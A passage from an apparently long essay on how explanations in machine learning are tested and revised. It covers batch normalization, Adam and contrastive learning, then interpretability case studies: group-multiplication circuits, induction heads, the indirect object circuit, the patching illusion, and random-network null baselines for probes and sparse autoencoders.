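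Maric and colleagues also recommend measuring quantities that should not change if the explanation is right. This would have been useful for batch normalization, which changes many things at once. Its inventors noted that it also prevents exploding gradients and makes training less sensitive to the starting weights. Any of these changes could have accompanied the benefit without causing it.

### Disrupt the mediator, or produce it without the method

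A stronger test keeps the method and disrupts the mediator, as in the third run of the damping example. If the benefit remains, the mediator was not necessary for it. Santurkar and colleagues ran this test by adding random shifts after each normalization layer, and the network still trained almost as well. The original paper could have included the same test on its small network for handwritten digits.

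The fourth run produces the mediator without the method. If the benefit does not appear, the mediator is not sufficient. This test would have caught the error in the claim that contrastive learning works by increasing mutual information. Reversible encoders keep mutual information at its maximum from the start, but their representations can be worse than raw pixels.

Running both tests is best because a mediator can be necessary without being sufficient, as the high learning rate was in the 110-layer network.

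### Remove the suspected cause

If a method's advantage comes from overcoming a particular difficulty, removing the difficulty should remove the advantage. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues used full-batch training to remove sampling noise, and Adam kept its lead over SGD. They also switched off dropout, the other source of randomness in their transformers, and saw the same trends.

Evidence against the noise explanation was already in print in 2019, the year the explanation appeared. If Adam's advantage came from resisting noise, it should have shrunk as batches grew and gradients became less noisy. But Kunstner, Chen and colleagues cite a paper from that year, by G. Zhang and colleagues, which found that Adam scaled better with batch size.

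Training with random rewards is the same kind of test, because random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. One Qwen model still showed much of the improvement, so correct rewards were not necessary for that part.

### Try a setting where the explanation predicts no effect

An explanation that names a cause also predicts where the effect should disappear. The cause is not necessary if the effect appears without it, and not sufficient if it is present without the effect.

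Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tested the rare-word explanation of Adam's advantage on human DNA, where no base is rare, and Adam still did better. They also encoded the same DNA in longer chunks, giving vocabularies of 257 and 4,097 tokens in which some tokens were much rarer than others, and Adam did better there too. Changing the encoding is a useful test because it changes token frequencies but not the underlying sequence.

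A milder version of this test needed no new experiments. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues note that a 2021 benchmark by Schmidt and colleagues had found Adam ahead on small image-generating networks trained on handwritten digits. These networks had neither a vocabulary of rare words nor a transformer's mixture of parts, the features on which two explanations were based three years later. Neither was presented as covering every case, so the benchmark did not refute them, but it did show that Adam's advantage had other sources.

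### Compare rival explanations under equal tuning

Poor settings for one method can create a gap between training methods that has nothing to do with the proposed mechanism. Researchers can test for this by giving each method a comparable search for good settings and checking whether the gap remains. If it disappears, there is nothing for the mechanism to explain. Researchers also need to test rival explanations in the same framework, because otherwise they can mistake differences between experiments for differences between causes.

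Zhang, Islamov and colleagues point out that the 2024 paper explaining Adam by differences between parts of a transformer used default momentum settings for both Adam and SGD. Later work suggested that SGD needs much higher momentum on language models, so the comparison may have put SGD at a disadvantage. Earlier benchmarks could not isolate the effect of batch size, because some fixed it and others let each entrant choose it.

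Giving two optimizers the same number of settings to tune does not guarantee a fair comparison. The 2026 experiments did this for Adam and SGD by setting Adam's β₁ equal to its β₂. At batch sizes near one, tuning β₁ and β₂ separately improved Adam and brought it closer to SGD, so the simplification had exaggerated SGD's lead at those batch sizes.

### How long the tests took

| Explanation | Published | Test that counted against it | Test published |
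|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization reduces covariate shift | 2015 | Measuring and disrupting the shift | 2018 |
| Batch normalization smooths the path of training | 2018 | Measuring smoothness over a single step | 2021 |
| Contrastive learning increases mutual information | 2018 | Holding the information constant | 2019 |
| Adam resists heavy-tailed noise | 2019 | Removing the noise | 2023 |
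| Warmup compensates for Adam's unreliable early averages | 2019 | Matching the result with a rule that ignores their variance | 2019 |
| Rare words or unlike parts give Adam its lead | 2024 | Trying other settings under equal tuning | 2026 |

The delays range from less than a year to four years, with a median of two and a half. They probably understate the usual delay, because the table cannot include explanations that nobody has tested.

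Limited computing power explains little of the delay in catching the error about batch normalization. Ioffe and Szegedy trained their unnormalized ImageNet network for 31 million steps. The test that overturned their explanation took 15,000 steps per run, about 1/2,000 as many, and used much smaller images. The test of the smoothness explanation used only 5,000 images, and the contrastive learning test used handwritten digits.

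Limited compute was a bigger obstacle for the tests of Adam. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues ran full-batch training on small tasks, including a language model with two transformer layers, but could not run it for as many steps as small-batch training. They concede that their results may describe only the beginning of training. The 2026 comparison needed hundreds of runs, which many university groups could not afford. A single small test on DNA would have taken far less compute, though it could not have ranked the explanations.

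### Why the tests came late

In December 2017, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in an award talk at NIPS, a leading conference in the field. Batch normalization was one of his examples. According to the University of Toronto slides, he asked the audience whether they wanted to know why reducing covariate shift speeds up training. The standard explanation, that batch normalization works by reducing this shift, was then two years old.

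In a follow-up, *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and his co-author Benjamin Recht clarified that they wanted controlled experiments like those of a physicist. Many listeners had taken the talk as a plea for more theory. The follow-up also complained that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks, and it corrected one of the talk's examples, a failed training run presented as evidence that gradient descent is fragile. A colleague had traced the failure to a change in rounding that turned Adam's β₂ from 0.999 into 1, which caused divisions by zero. Someone caught the mistaken explanation within about a week because the cause was specific enough to check.

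In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun rejected the comparison with alchemy as insulting and wrong. He argued that inventing new methods is as much a goal as understanding them, and that historically, working devices have usually come before the theory. This is a good defence of using batch normalization without knowing why it works, but not of publishing an untested explanation, which the method does not need.

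Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that such explanations get published because authors with strong results may feel free to add unsupported explanations of them, and reviewers may feel they have to accept a paper with impressive numbers. Rapid growth had also left the field short of experienced reviewers. Lipton and Steinhardt recommend that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or build a system. They also want papers to mark open questions clearly, since researchers tend to neglect a question they believe someone has answered.

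The rewards for inventing a method do not depend on its explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy's paper received a test of time award in 2025, and the accompanying talk was titled "Batch Normalization: the right, the wrong, and the unexpected". *BatchNorm ten years on* (2025), a blog post about the talk, says the paper deserved the award because the method is widely used and made very deep networks practical. It calls the later research on why the method works the most interesting part of the talk.

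Vaguely defined mediators also delayed the discovery of errors. A critic can't refute a claim about "internal covariate shift" without first deciding what to measure, and a defender can always reply that the critic measured the wrong thing. Santurkar and colleagues therefore had to test two definitions. The name added to the confusion, because a familiar technical term can make an undefined idea seem precise. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that covariate shift already had a narrower meaning, in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and correct labels does not.

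Nguyen points out that deep learning researchers usually start from a result they can reproduce and explore from there, instead of stating a prediction and testing it. Exploration is a good way to find methods, but an explanation written after the results has not yet been tested in a way that could prove it wrong.

There is a reasonable case for publishing before running such tests. Lipton and Steinhardt cite the 2012 breakthrough in image classification, where researchers combined several techniques without testing each one separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the experiments were so expensive and the result so important that waiting might not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt also argue, however, that higher standards often require "only a few extra days of experiments", and the history of batch normalization supports them. Researchers who cannot spare those days can still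 label their explanation as a hypothesis.

### How the tests can mislead

Measuring an effect as a difference or as a ratio can change the conclusion. Suppose a method cuts the loss from 4 to 2 in an ordinary network, and from 2 to 1 when an experimenter fixes the mediator. The reduction shrinks from 2 to 1, so the mediator seems important if we measure differences. But the method halves the loss in both cases, so the mediator seems irrelevant if we measure ratios. Pearl accepts either measure, though most researchers use differences. Comparisons between settings have the same problem. In the 2026 experiments, SGD's loss was 0.127 higher than Adam's on DNA and 0.026 higher on molecules. As percentages, the gaps were 11% and 20%, which makes the gap on molecules the larger one. The smoothness measurements had a different flaw, which was that they covered distances the training steps never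 reached.

Interventions can also change things they were not meant to change. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives the example of a placebo trial, which should separate a drug's chemical action from patients' expectations. If the drug has noticeable side effects, patients can guess that they are taking it, which changes their expectations. Training experiments have the same problem. Full-batch training removes noise but also reduces the number of steps. Filling Adam's running average of squared gradients before training also changed two things at once. According to *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), some threats to conclusions about mediators remain even in experiments.

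An intervention's result is easier to interpret when it is known whether its side effects help or hurt training. Random shifts stopped the unnormalized network from training, so they are unlikely to have helped the normalized one, and a side effect is an implausible reason for the benefit of normalization surviving. By contrast, when an intervention improves training and could have done so in more than one way, the result is ambiguous. A second intervention with different side effects can then help distinguish between the possible explanations.

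Causes are harder to identify when each can produce the same result on its own. Suppose a language model has both rare words and dissimilar parts, and either would be enough to give Adam its full lead. Removing the rare words would leave the lead intact, and so would making the parts alike. A researcher who tried each change separately would wrongly dismiss both causes, and would have to make both changes together to see that they matter.

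Causes can also strengthen each other, as the changes to ResNet50 did. The smoother activation function on its own shifted the difference in loss towards Adam by 0.213, but by 0.594 once Zhang, Islamov and colleagues had also replaced the normalization layer. Testing every combination would reveal such interactions, but three possible changes require eight versions of the network, and ten require 1,024. Researchers therefore usually test only some combinations, and a cause that makes no difference in those may still matter in others.

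## Have explanations of circuits been revised in the same way?

Later work has revised explanations of circuits for much the same reasons as explanations of training methods. The original researchers relied on evidence that rival explanations also predicted, or chose a measure that did not match their claim. But in three well-studied cases the revisions were milder than for batch normalization. Later tests narrowed the original explanations without overturning them, and many of the first observations held up.

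### Three explanations of a card-shuffling network

Three cards have six possible orders, so there are six ways to shuffle them, counting the one that leaves the order unchanged. Doing two shuffles in a row always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call this system the symmetric group S3, and the five-card version, S5, has 120 shuffles. Several teams have trained small networks to take two shuffles as input and output the single shuffle with the same effect. The task suits interpretability research because the networks have only one hidden layer and a researcher can check every possible input.

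Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks multiply matrices. Place the three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every shuffle then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2-by-2 matrix can describe, and multiplying two matrices combines the two shuffles. Write ρ(a) for the matrix of shuffle a. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer c:

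score(c) = trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If c is right, ρ(c)⁻¹ undoes the other two matrices, so the product is the identity matrix, whose trace of 2 is the highest possible score.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and reached a different conclusion. They found no matrix multiplication except in one part of the network, which multiplies single numbers (1 or −1) to compute whether the combined shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other neurons typically respond to where one card ends up, though some group the shuffles in other ways.

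A neuron can test whether card 1 ends up in place 3. The first shuffle sends card 1 to some place, and the second moves a card from some place to place 3. If the two places are the same, card 1 ends up in place 3. The first shuffle contributes −1, 0 or 1 to the neuron, depending on whether it sends card 1 to place 1, 2 or 3. The second contributes 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether it takes the card from place 1, 2 or 3. The sum is zero only if the places match. Because the hidden layer turns negative sums into zero, a single neuron also outputs zero for some mismatches, and other neurons must detect those. A positive output is evidence against every shuffle that moves card 1 to place 3, a set that mathematicians call a coset. Nine tests, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify the answer.

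Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. Three arrows can be drawn from the centre of the triangle to its corners, and the matrices of S3 only ever move these arrows onto one another. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues call a set of arrows with this property a ρ-set. In their explanation, the network has one neuron for each pair of arrows, so nine in this example. The numbers a neuron adds up are the arrows' positions along a fixed direction that all nine neurons share. If the arrows lie at 1, 0 and −1, the result is the neuron just described. The coset explanation had not specified these numbers, and many other choices would also cancel when the places match.

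The arrows determine the output weights too. In S3, a neuron's output lowers the score of every answer in its coset by the full amount and raises the other scores by half as much. Adding up all nine neurons gives the scores in the last column:

| Candidate answers | Cards in the right place | Matrix score | ρ-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Three that swap two of the cards | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 and −1 |
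| Two that misplace every card | 0 | −1 | −1 and −1 |

The right answer has the highest score in every column. The matrix score is always one less than the number of cards in the right place, so a network that only counted those cards would look exactly like one that multiplied matrices. The matrix scores also account for 80% of the variance in the ρ-set scores. Chughtai and colleagues had found that matrix scores of two kinds explained 84.8% of the variance in their main network's outputs on S5, and they took this as evidence for matrix multiplication. The example shows why a fit that close is not enough to establish that a network multiplies matrices.

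The matrix and ρ-set explanations are also more similar than they look. The ρ-set formula implies that the neurons together compute ρ(a) M ρ(b) for a fixed matrix M. The 2023 matrix explanation is the special case in which M only changes the scale.

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with interventions. When they flipped the sign of both shuffles' contributions, accuracy stayed at 100%, but when they flipped only one, it fell to 0%. They also lowered the loss by replacing the hidden layer's function with the absolute value, so that every mismatch gave a positive output. The matrix explanation doesn't predict that improvement. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, so passing these tests was weak evidence for that explanation.

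The ρ-set account also explains a puzzling result from the 2023 paper, that networks trained on S5 learn one type of 4-by-4 matrix much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has 5 arrows for the common type and 10 for the rare one, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

### Compact proofs

An incomplete explanation can pass many intervention tests, so Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also used a more demanding test, the compact proof, introduced by Gross and colleagues. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee something about the network's accuracy.

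Running a network for S5 on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles establishes its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A good explanation should provide a shortcut. The researchers first build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculate how far the right answer leads the others. They then calculate an upper limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose because its weights differ from the ideal ones. Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points. If the limit is 7, the real network must also be right. If the limit is 12, the proof counts that input as a failure, even though the network may answer it correctly. A wrong explanation can therefore lower the accuracy that the proof guarantees, but it can't make the guarantee false.

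The ρ-set explanation saves time because the idealized scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the right answer. One input is enough to find the lead for all 14,400. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5, nearly all of which answered every input correctly:

| Explanation used | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None (brute force) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
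| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups of networks. The ρ-set proof, which ran about three times faster than brute force, guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks but almost nothing for roughly half. Many of the failures had identifiable causes. In some networks the neurons did not share one direction, and in others some pairs of arrows had no neuron. The researchers say they understand only about half of the networks. They noticed this gap because the proofs failed, even though every network had the properties that the two earlier papers described.

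Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not prove a useful bound from either earlier explanation. They accept that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, although a tight bound is strong evidence for one. Someone has to translate the informal explanation into a proof, and a more skilful translation might give a better bound.

The matrix explanation is best described as narrowed. It correctly describes how the networks handle even and odd shuffles, but for larger matrices the ρ-set circuit reaches the answer without using the plain product ρ(a)ρ(b). The coset explanation describes individual neurons accurately but does not fully explain how they work together. The ρ-set explanation holds for about half of the networks.

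### Induction heads

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn from its prompt without changes to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it, even in large models. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the score of the word that followed it. If a story introduces Marlow Quint and later mentions "Marlow", an induction head makes "Quint" more likely to come next.

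Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and found that induction heads formed early, just as in-context learning suddenly improved. When they changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and in the paper's summary they called it "preliminary and indirect". They clearly labelled their explanation as a hypothesis, as Lipton and Steinhardt recommend. Even so, it had become the prevailing explanation of in-context learning by the time Yin and Steinhardt tested it in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025).

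Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for two measurements. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the extra context has lowered it by 0.4. They preferred this measure because it does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular skill. Most researchers instead measure few-shot accuracy. They show the model several solved examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and check whether it can solve the next one.

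A rival explanation for few-shot accuracy emerged after 2022, when Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, found that some attention heads produce a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. To find these heads, researchers scramble the answers in a prompt's examples so the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on unscrambled prompts. If the right answer becomes more likely, that head carries information about the task.

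Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They used 26 tasks to identify function vector heads and another 19 to measure the effect of removing heads. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. But the two properties were correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

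This correlation had probably misled earlier studies. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the experiment but kept any head that was also in the top 2% for function vectors. They likewise kept the top induction heads when they removed function vector heads.

| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the gain from a longer context |
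|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | No worse than random heads in models above 1 billion weights | The larger effect in models above 345 million weights |
| Function vector heads | A large drop, especially in larger models | The smaller effect in those models |

Few-shot accuracy therefore depended mainly on function vector heads, while the measure Olsson and colleagues used depended more on induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt think this difference in measures is the main reason their results conflict with earlier work. Model size also mattered. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the early studies had concentrated on small models.

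The new experiments may understate how much induction heads normally matter, because other heads may compensate when they are removed. Removing induction heads while keeping every head that ranks highly for function vectors also leaves some strong induction heads in place. This test shows that the other induction heads add little, but not whether the shared heads are useful for induction or for function vectors. The evidence that function vector heads matter is firmer, because removing those with low induction scores still seriously hurt performance.

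Removing heads from a finished model also can't show what they contributed during training. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and few-shot accuracy began to rise around the same time. Function vector heads appeared only after about 16,000 steps. Many of these heads began with high induction scores that later fell, but no induction head began as a function vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to function vectors. One could test this by preventing induction heads from forming and checking whether function vector heads still appear, but Yin and Steinhardt left that experiment to future work.

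Later work has narrowed the claim that induction heads explain in-context learning. Induction heads exist and complete repeated patterns, and there is strong causal evidence that they produce most in-context learning in small models made only of attention layers. In larger models, they still contribute more than function vector heads to the gain from a longer context, though the gap shrinks as models grow. But they are not the main source of few-shot accuracy in models with more than 1 billion weights.

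### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in more than 99% of such sentences, and the average difference was 3.56.

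Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that John appears twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, carry this signal to the end of the sentence, mainly as the position of the repeated name. The signal makes the name mover heads attend less to John, so they copy Mary to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of the heads outside the circuit with average values, the logit difference was still 3.10, or 87% of the original.

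The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John instead gave a rate of 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

Their own tests also exposed gaps. When they removed all the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight backup heads took over, so they added those heads to the circuit. They then reasoned that if the circuit was complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should have the same effect. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but by searching deliberately they found sets for which the results differed by up to 3.09, almost the entire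 original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so faithfulness alone could not show which circuit was more complete. They also did not analyze the MLP layers, which process each position separately, although the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

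### The patching illusion

Wang and colleagues patched whole heads, but later methods patch a single direction within a component's activations to find exactly where a model stores a piece of information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the model's output as intended even in a component that the model does not use for the task.

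Suppose a component has two activations. The first is 1 if Mary comes before John and −1 if John comes first, but the next layer doesn't use it. The second is always 0 on real sentences, but the next layer would multiply any other value by 2. The first activation is disconnected and the second is dormant, so the component has no effect on the answer.

Now run the model on a sentence where John comes first, which gives the activations (−1, 0), and patch in values from a sentence where Mary comes first, which gives (1, 0). Patching along the diagonal replaces only the part of the activations that lies in the direction (1, 1). To find that part, take the average of the two numbers and put it in both places. It is (−0.5, −0.5) for the first sentence and (0.5, 0.5) for the second, so the patch adds (1, 1):

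| What the experimenter patches | Patched activations | Effect on the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The first activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both activations | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal only | (0, 1) | 2 |

The disconnected activation differs between the sentences, and the diagonal patch transfers this difference to the dormant activation. The result is a state that no real sentence produces. An experimenter who tried only the diagonal patch would conclude that the model uses the component to determine which name came first.

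Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained one direction in the MLP layer between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution, and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to. They trained each direction to change the model's answer by changing the apparent order of the names. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

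| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on activity that the rest of the model ignores, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, so the direction there probably carries the position of the names. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the original layer.

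### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. Some of them had developed the method for training directions that Makelov and colleagues used. They mainly argued that the test for illusions can reject a good explanation. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the illusion with a toy network that has three hidden units and copies its input x to its output. The hidden units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output adds them up with weights of 0, 2 and 1, so the third unit carries the signal. But part of that unit's direction is disconnected from the output, because some combined changes to the second and third units cancel out. If the input is 1 and we patch in the third unit's value for an input of 5, the output becomes 5. If we first remove the disconnected part of the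 direction, as the test requires, the output reaches only 1.8, so the test rejects a direction that both sides consider correct.

They also questioned whether there was any effect in the MLP layer to explain. The patch removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name but changed its choice in only 4.2% of cases, which they regarded as a failure to find anything. A patch can remove about half of the preference without changing the answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several components contribute to the same signal, so three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

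The two teams mostly agree on the data. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment, they could change the model's choice in 70% of cases through the residual stream but in only 4% through the MLP layer, and they concluded that the MLP layer holds hardly any information about the names' positions. Their toy example is a good reason not to rely only on removing the disconnected part as a test, but it doesn't affect the result for patching the whole MLP layer, which involves no such removal. The layer could in principle contain two signals that always cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the same pattern should appear in almost any MLP layer between two parts that exchange information. A successful patch along one direction is therefore weak evidence unless other tests support it.

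The illusion does not refute the indirect object circuit, since Makelov and colleagues relied on that circuit to judge which of their directions was genuine. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, pair the circuit paper with the illusion paper to argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind causal claims.

### Later tests of the circuit

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tests the circuit itself and reports that the circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by removing whole heads. The 87% figure therefore depends on how they tested the circuit as much as on the circuit itself.

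A more serious problem appears when the sentences change. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes tests on new kinds of sentences, including some that repeat both names. An explanation should reproduce the model's behaviour, but the circuit did much better on these sentences than the full model. This happened because the ablation used to isolate the circuit leaves the heads that detect repetition with information about only one word, the second mention of John. The isolated circuit therefore always rules out John, even when Mary also appears twice, whereas the full model responds to both repetitions. The original sentences repeat only one name, so they could not reveal this shortcut. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted that a second mention of Mary would cause the model to make mistakes, but their isolated circuit does not make them.

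The circuit also seems to involve more heads than the original description suggests. Wu, Geiger and colleagues patched heads one at a time in the layer that adds most of the information about the names' positions, and no head could change the model's choice by itself. Wang and colleagues had already identified the two most important heads, but the full effect required all the heads in the layer. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that backup heads make it harder to speak of a unique circuit for a behaviour.

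Later work has narrowed the explanation. The main steps, detecting the repeated name and copying the other one, have held up for the original kind of sentence, and later experiments recovered several of the same heads. But the 26-head circuit doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on modified sentences, and the original account didn't explain the role of the MLP layers. Researchers still use the circuit as a reference. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses it to study how models compensate for missing heads, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the same task to examine whether circuits can explain a model's errors as well as its successes.

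## Do interpretability methods find structure in random networks?

In one experiment on the patching illusion, researchers gave a layer random weights and still found a direction that seemed to control the answer. This test provides a null baseline, the result a method gives when the claimed structure is absent. If a method finds as much in a random network as in a trained one, its findings are not evidence of anything the trained network learned. Several common interpretability methods do badly on this check, though the extent depends on the measure and on what the experimenter randomizes.

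### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis methods of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The error came from testing many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05, a test has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect, so testing 1,000 spots in a dead brain produces about 50 false positives.

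In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) got a similar result from a language model. They gave BERT random weights, ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components, the directions along which these averages varied most, were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it wasn't trained on.

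Multiple comparisons may explain the correlations, but they are less likely to explain the probe's success on new sentences. A random network responds to each word fairly consistently, so its average activation over a sentence keeps some information about which words the sentence contains. A probe can then learn that activations typical of "awful" go with negative reviews. This information comes from the text, not from anything the network learned.

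Researchers have tested interpretability methods on randomized networks since at least 2018. That year, Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. The maps could look plausible even after the researchers randomized the classifier's weights. Lan and colleagues now include null baselines in their proposed guidelines for auditing interpretability studies.

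### Testing against random networks

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues turned the check into a statistical test. The researcher first chooses a score, such as a probe's accuracy, and measures it on the trained network. The next step is to give the same architecture random weights and repeat the whole analysis, including the training of a new probe. After doing this for B random networks, the researcher calculates

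p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats all 20 random networks, p is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network does as well, p is 2/21, or 0.095, so the trained network has to beat all 20 for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level.

They applied the test to three kinds of probe, using 20 random networks for each:

| What the probe predicted | Trained network | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
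|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better, especially in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better, by much less |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Far better, even at the word embeddings | Significantly better by the final layers |

For the place names, the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone beat guessing by about 100 standard deviations, so much of the geographic information was present before the first layer. The final layers of the trained network still beat the randomized ones by about 25 standard deviations.

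BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its lead over the random networks grew in the later layers, and with only 20 random networks, the result becomes insignificant if even one matches BERT by chance. The test also has the salmon study's multiple-comparisons problem on a small scale, because it examines each layer separately. The simplest correction for BERT's 12 layers would lower the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.004, which would require at least 239 random networks to reach. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call passing the test a very low bar.

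### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same question applies to sparse autoencoders on a larger scale, because one dictionary can contain tens of thousands of items. That is far too many for people to check, so researchers often use an auto-interpretability score. A language model reads passages in which an item is active and writes a short explanation of it. A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the words marked in new passages are where the item is active. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

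In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with several random versions. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they randomized everything except the trained word embeddings. In a control, they gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

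In the largest model, the auto-interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The dictionaries also often reconstructed the activations of both versions similarly well. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which agrees with an earlier study of one-layer transformers. So the score can distinguish trained from random models in some settings, but a high score does not by itself show that an item reflects something the model learned.

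The random networks did differ from the trained ones on a simpler measure, the entropy of the words that activate an item. An item that is active only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if items come to represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise. Their items tended to respond to only one word or a few, which makes them easy to explain.

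Why should a random network have interpretable items at all? Suppose each input x combines a few concepts out of many. We can write it as x = Dz, where z is a long list of concept strengths, nearly all zero, and D holds a direction for each concept. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same, so a sparse autoencoder can find the same concepts in the output. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, which could destroy this structure. But when Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer network, the outputs were even easier to describe with a few active items than the original vectors. They did not determine whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure from the text or add some of their own.

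### Partly random dictionaries

Another null baseline keeps the trained language model and randomizes part of the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder's encoder determines how strongly each dictionary item is active, and its decoder gives each item a direction. The autoencoder reconstructs the activations by multiplying each active item's direction by its strength and adding up the results.

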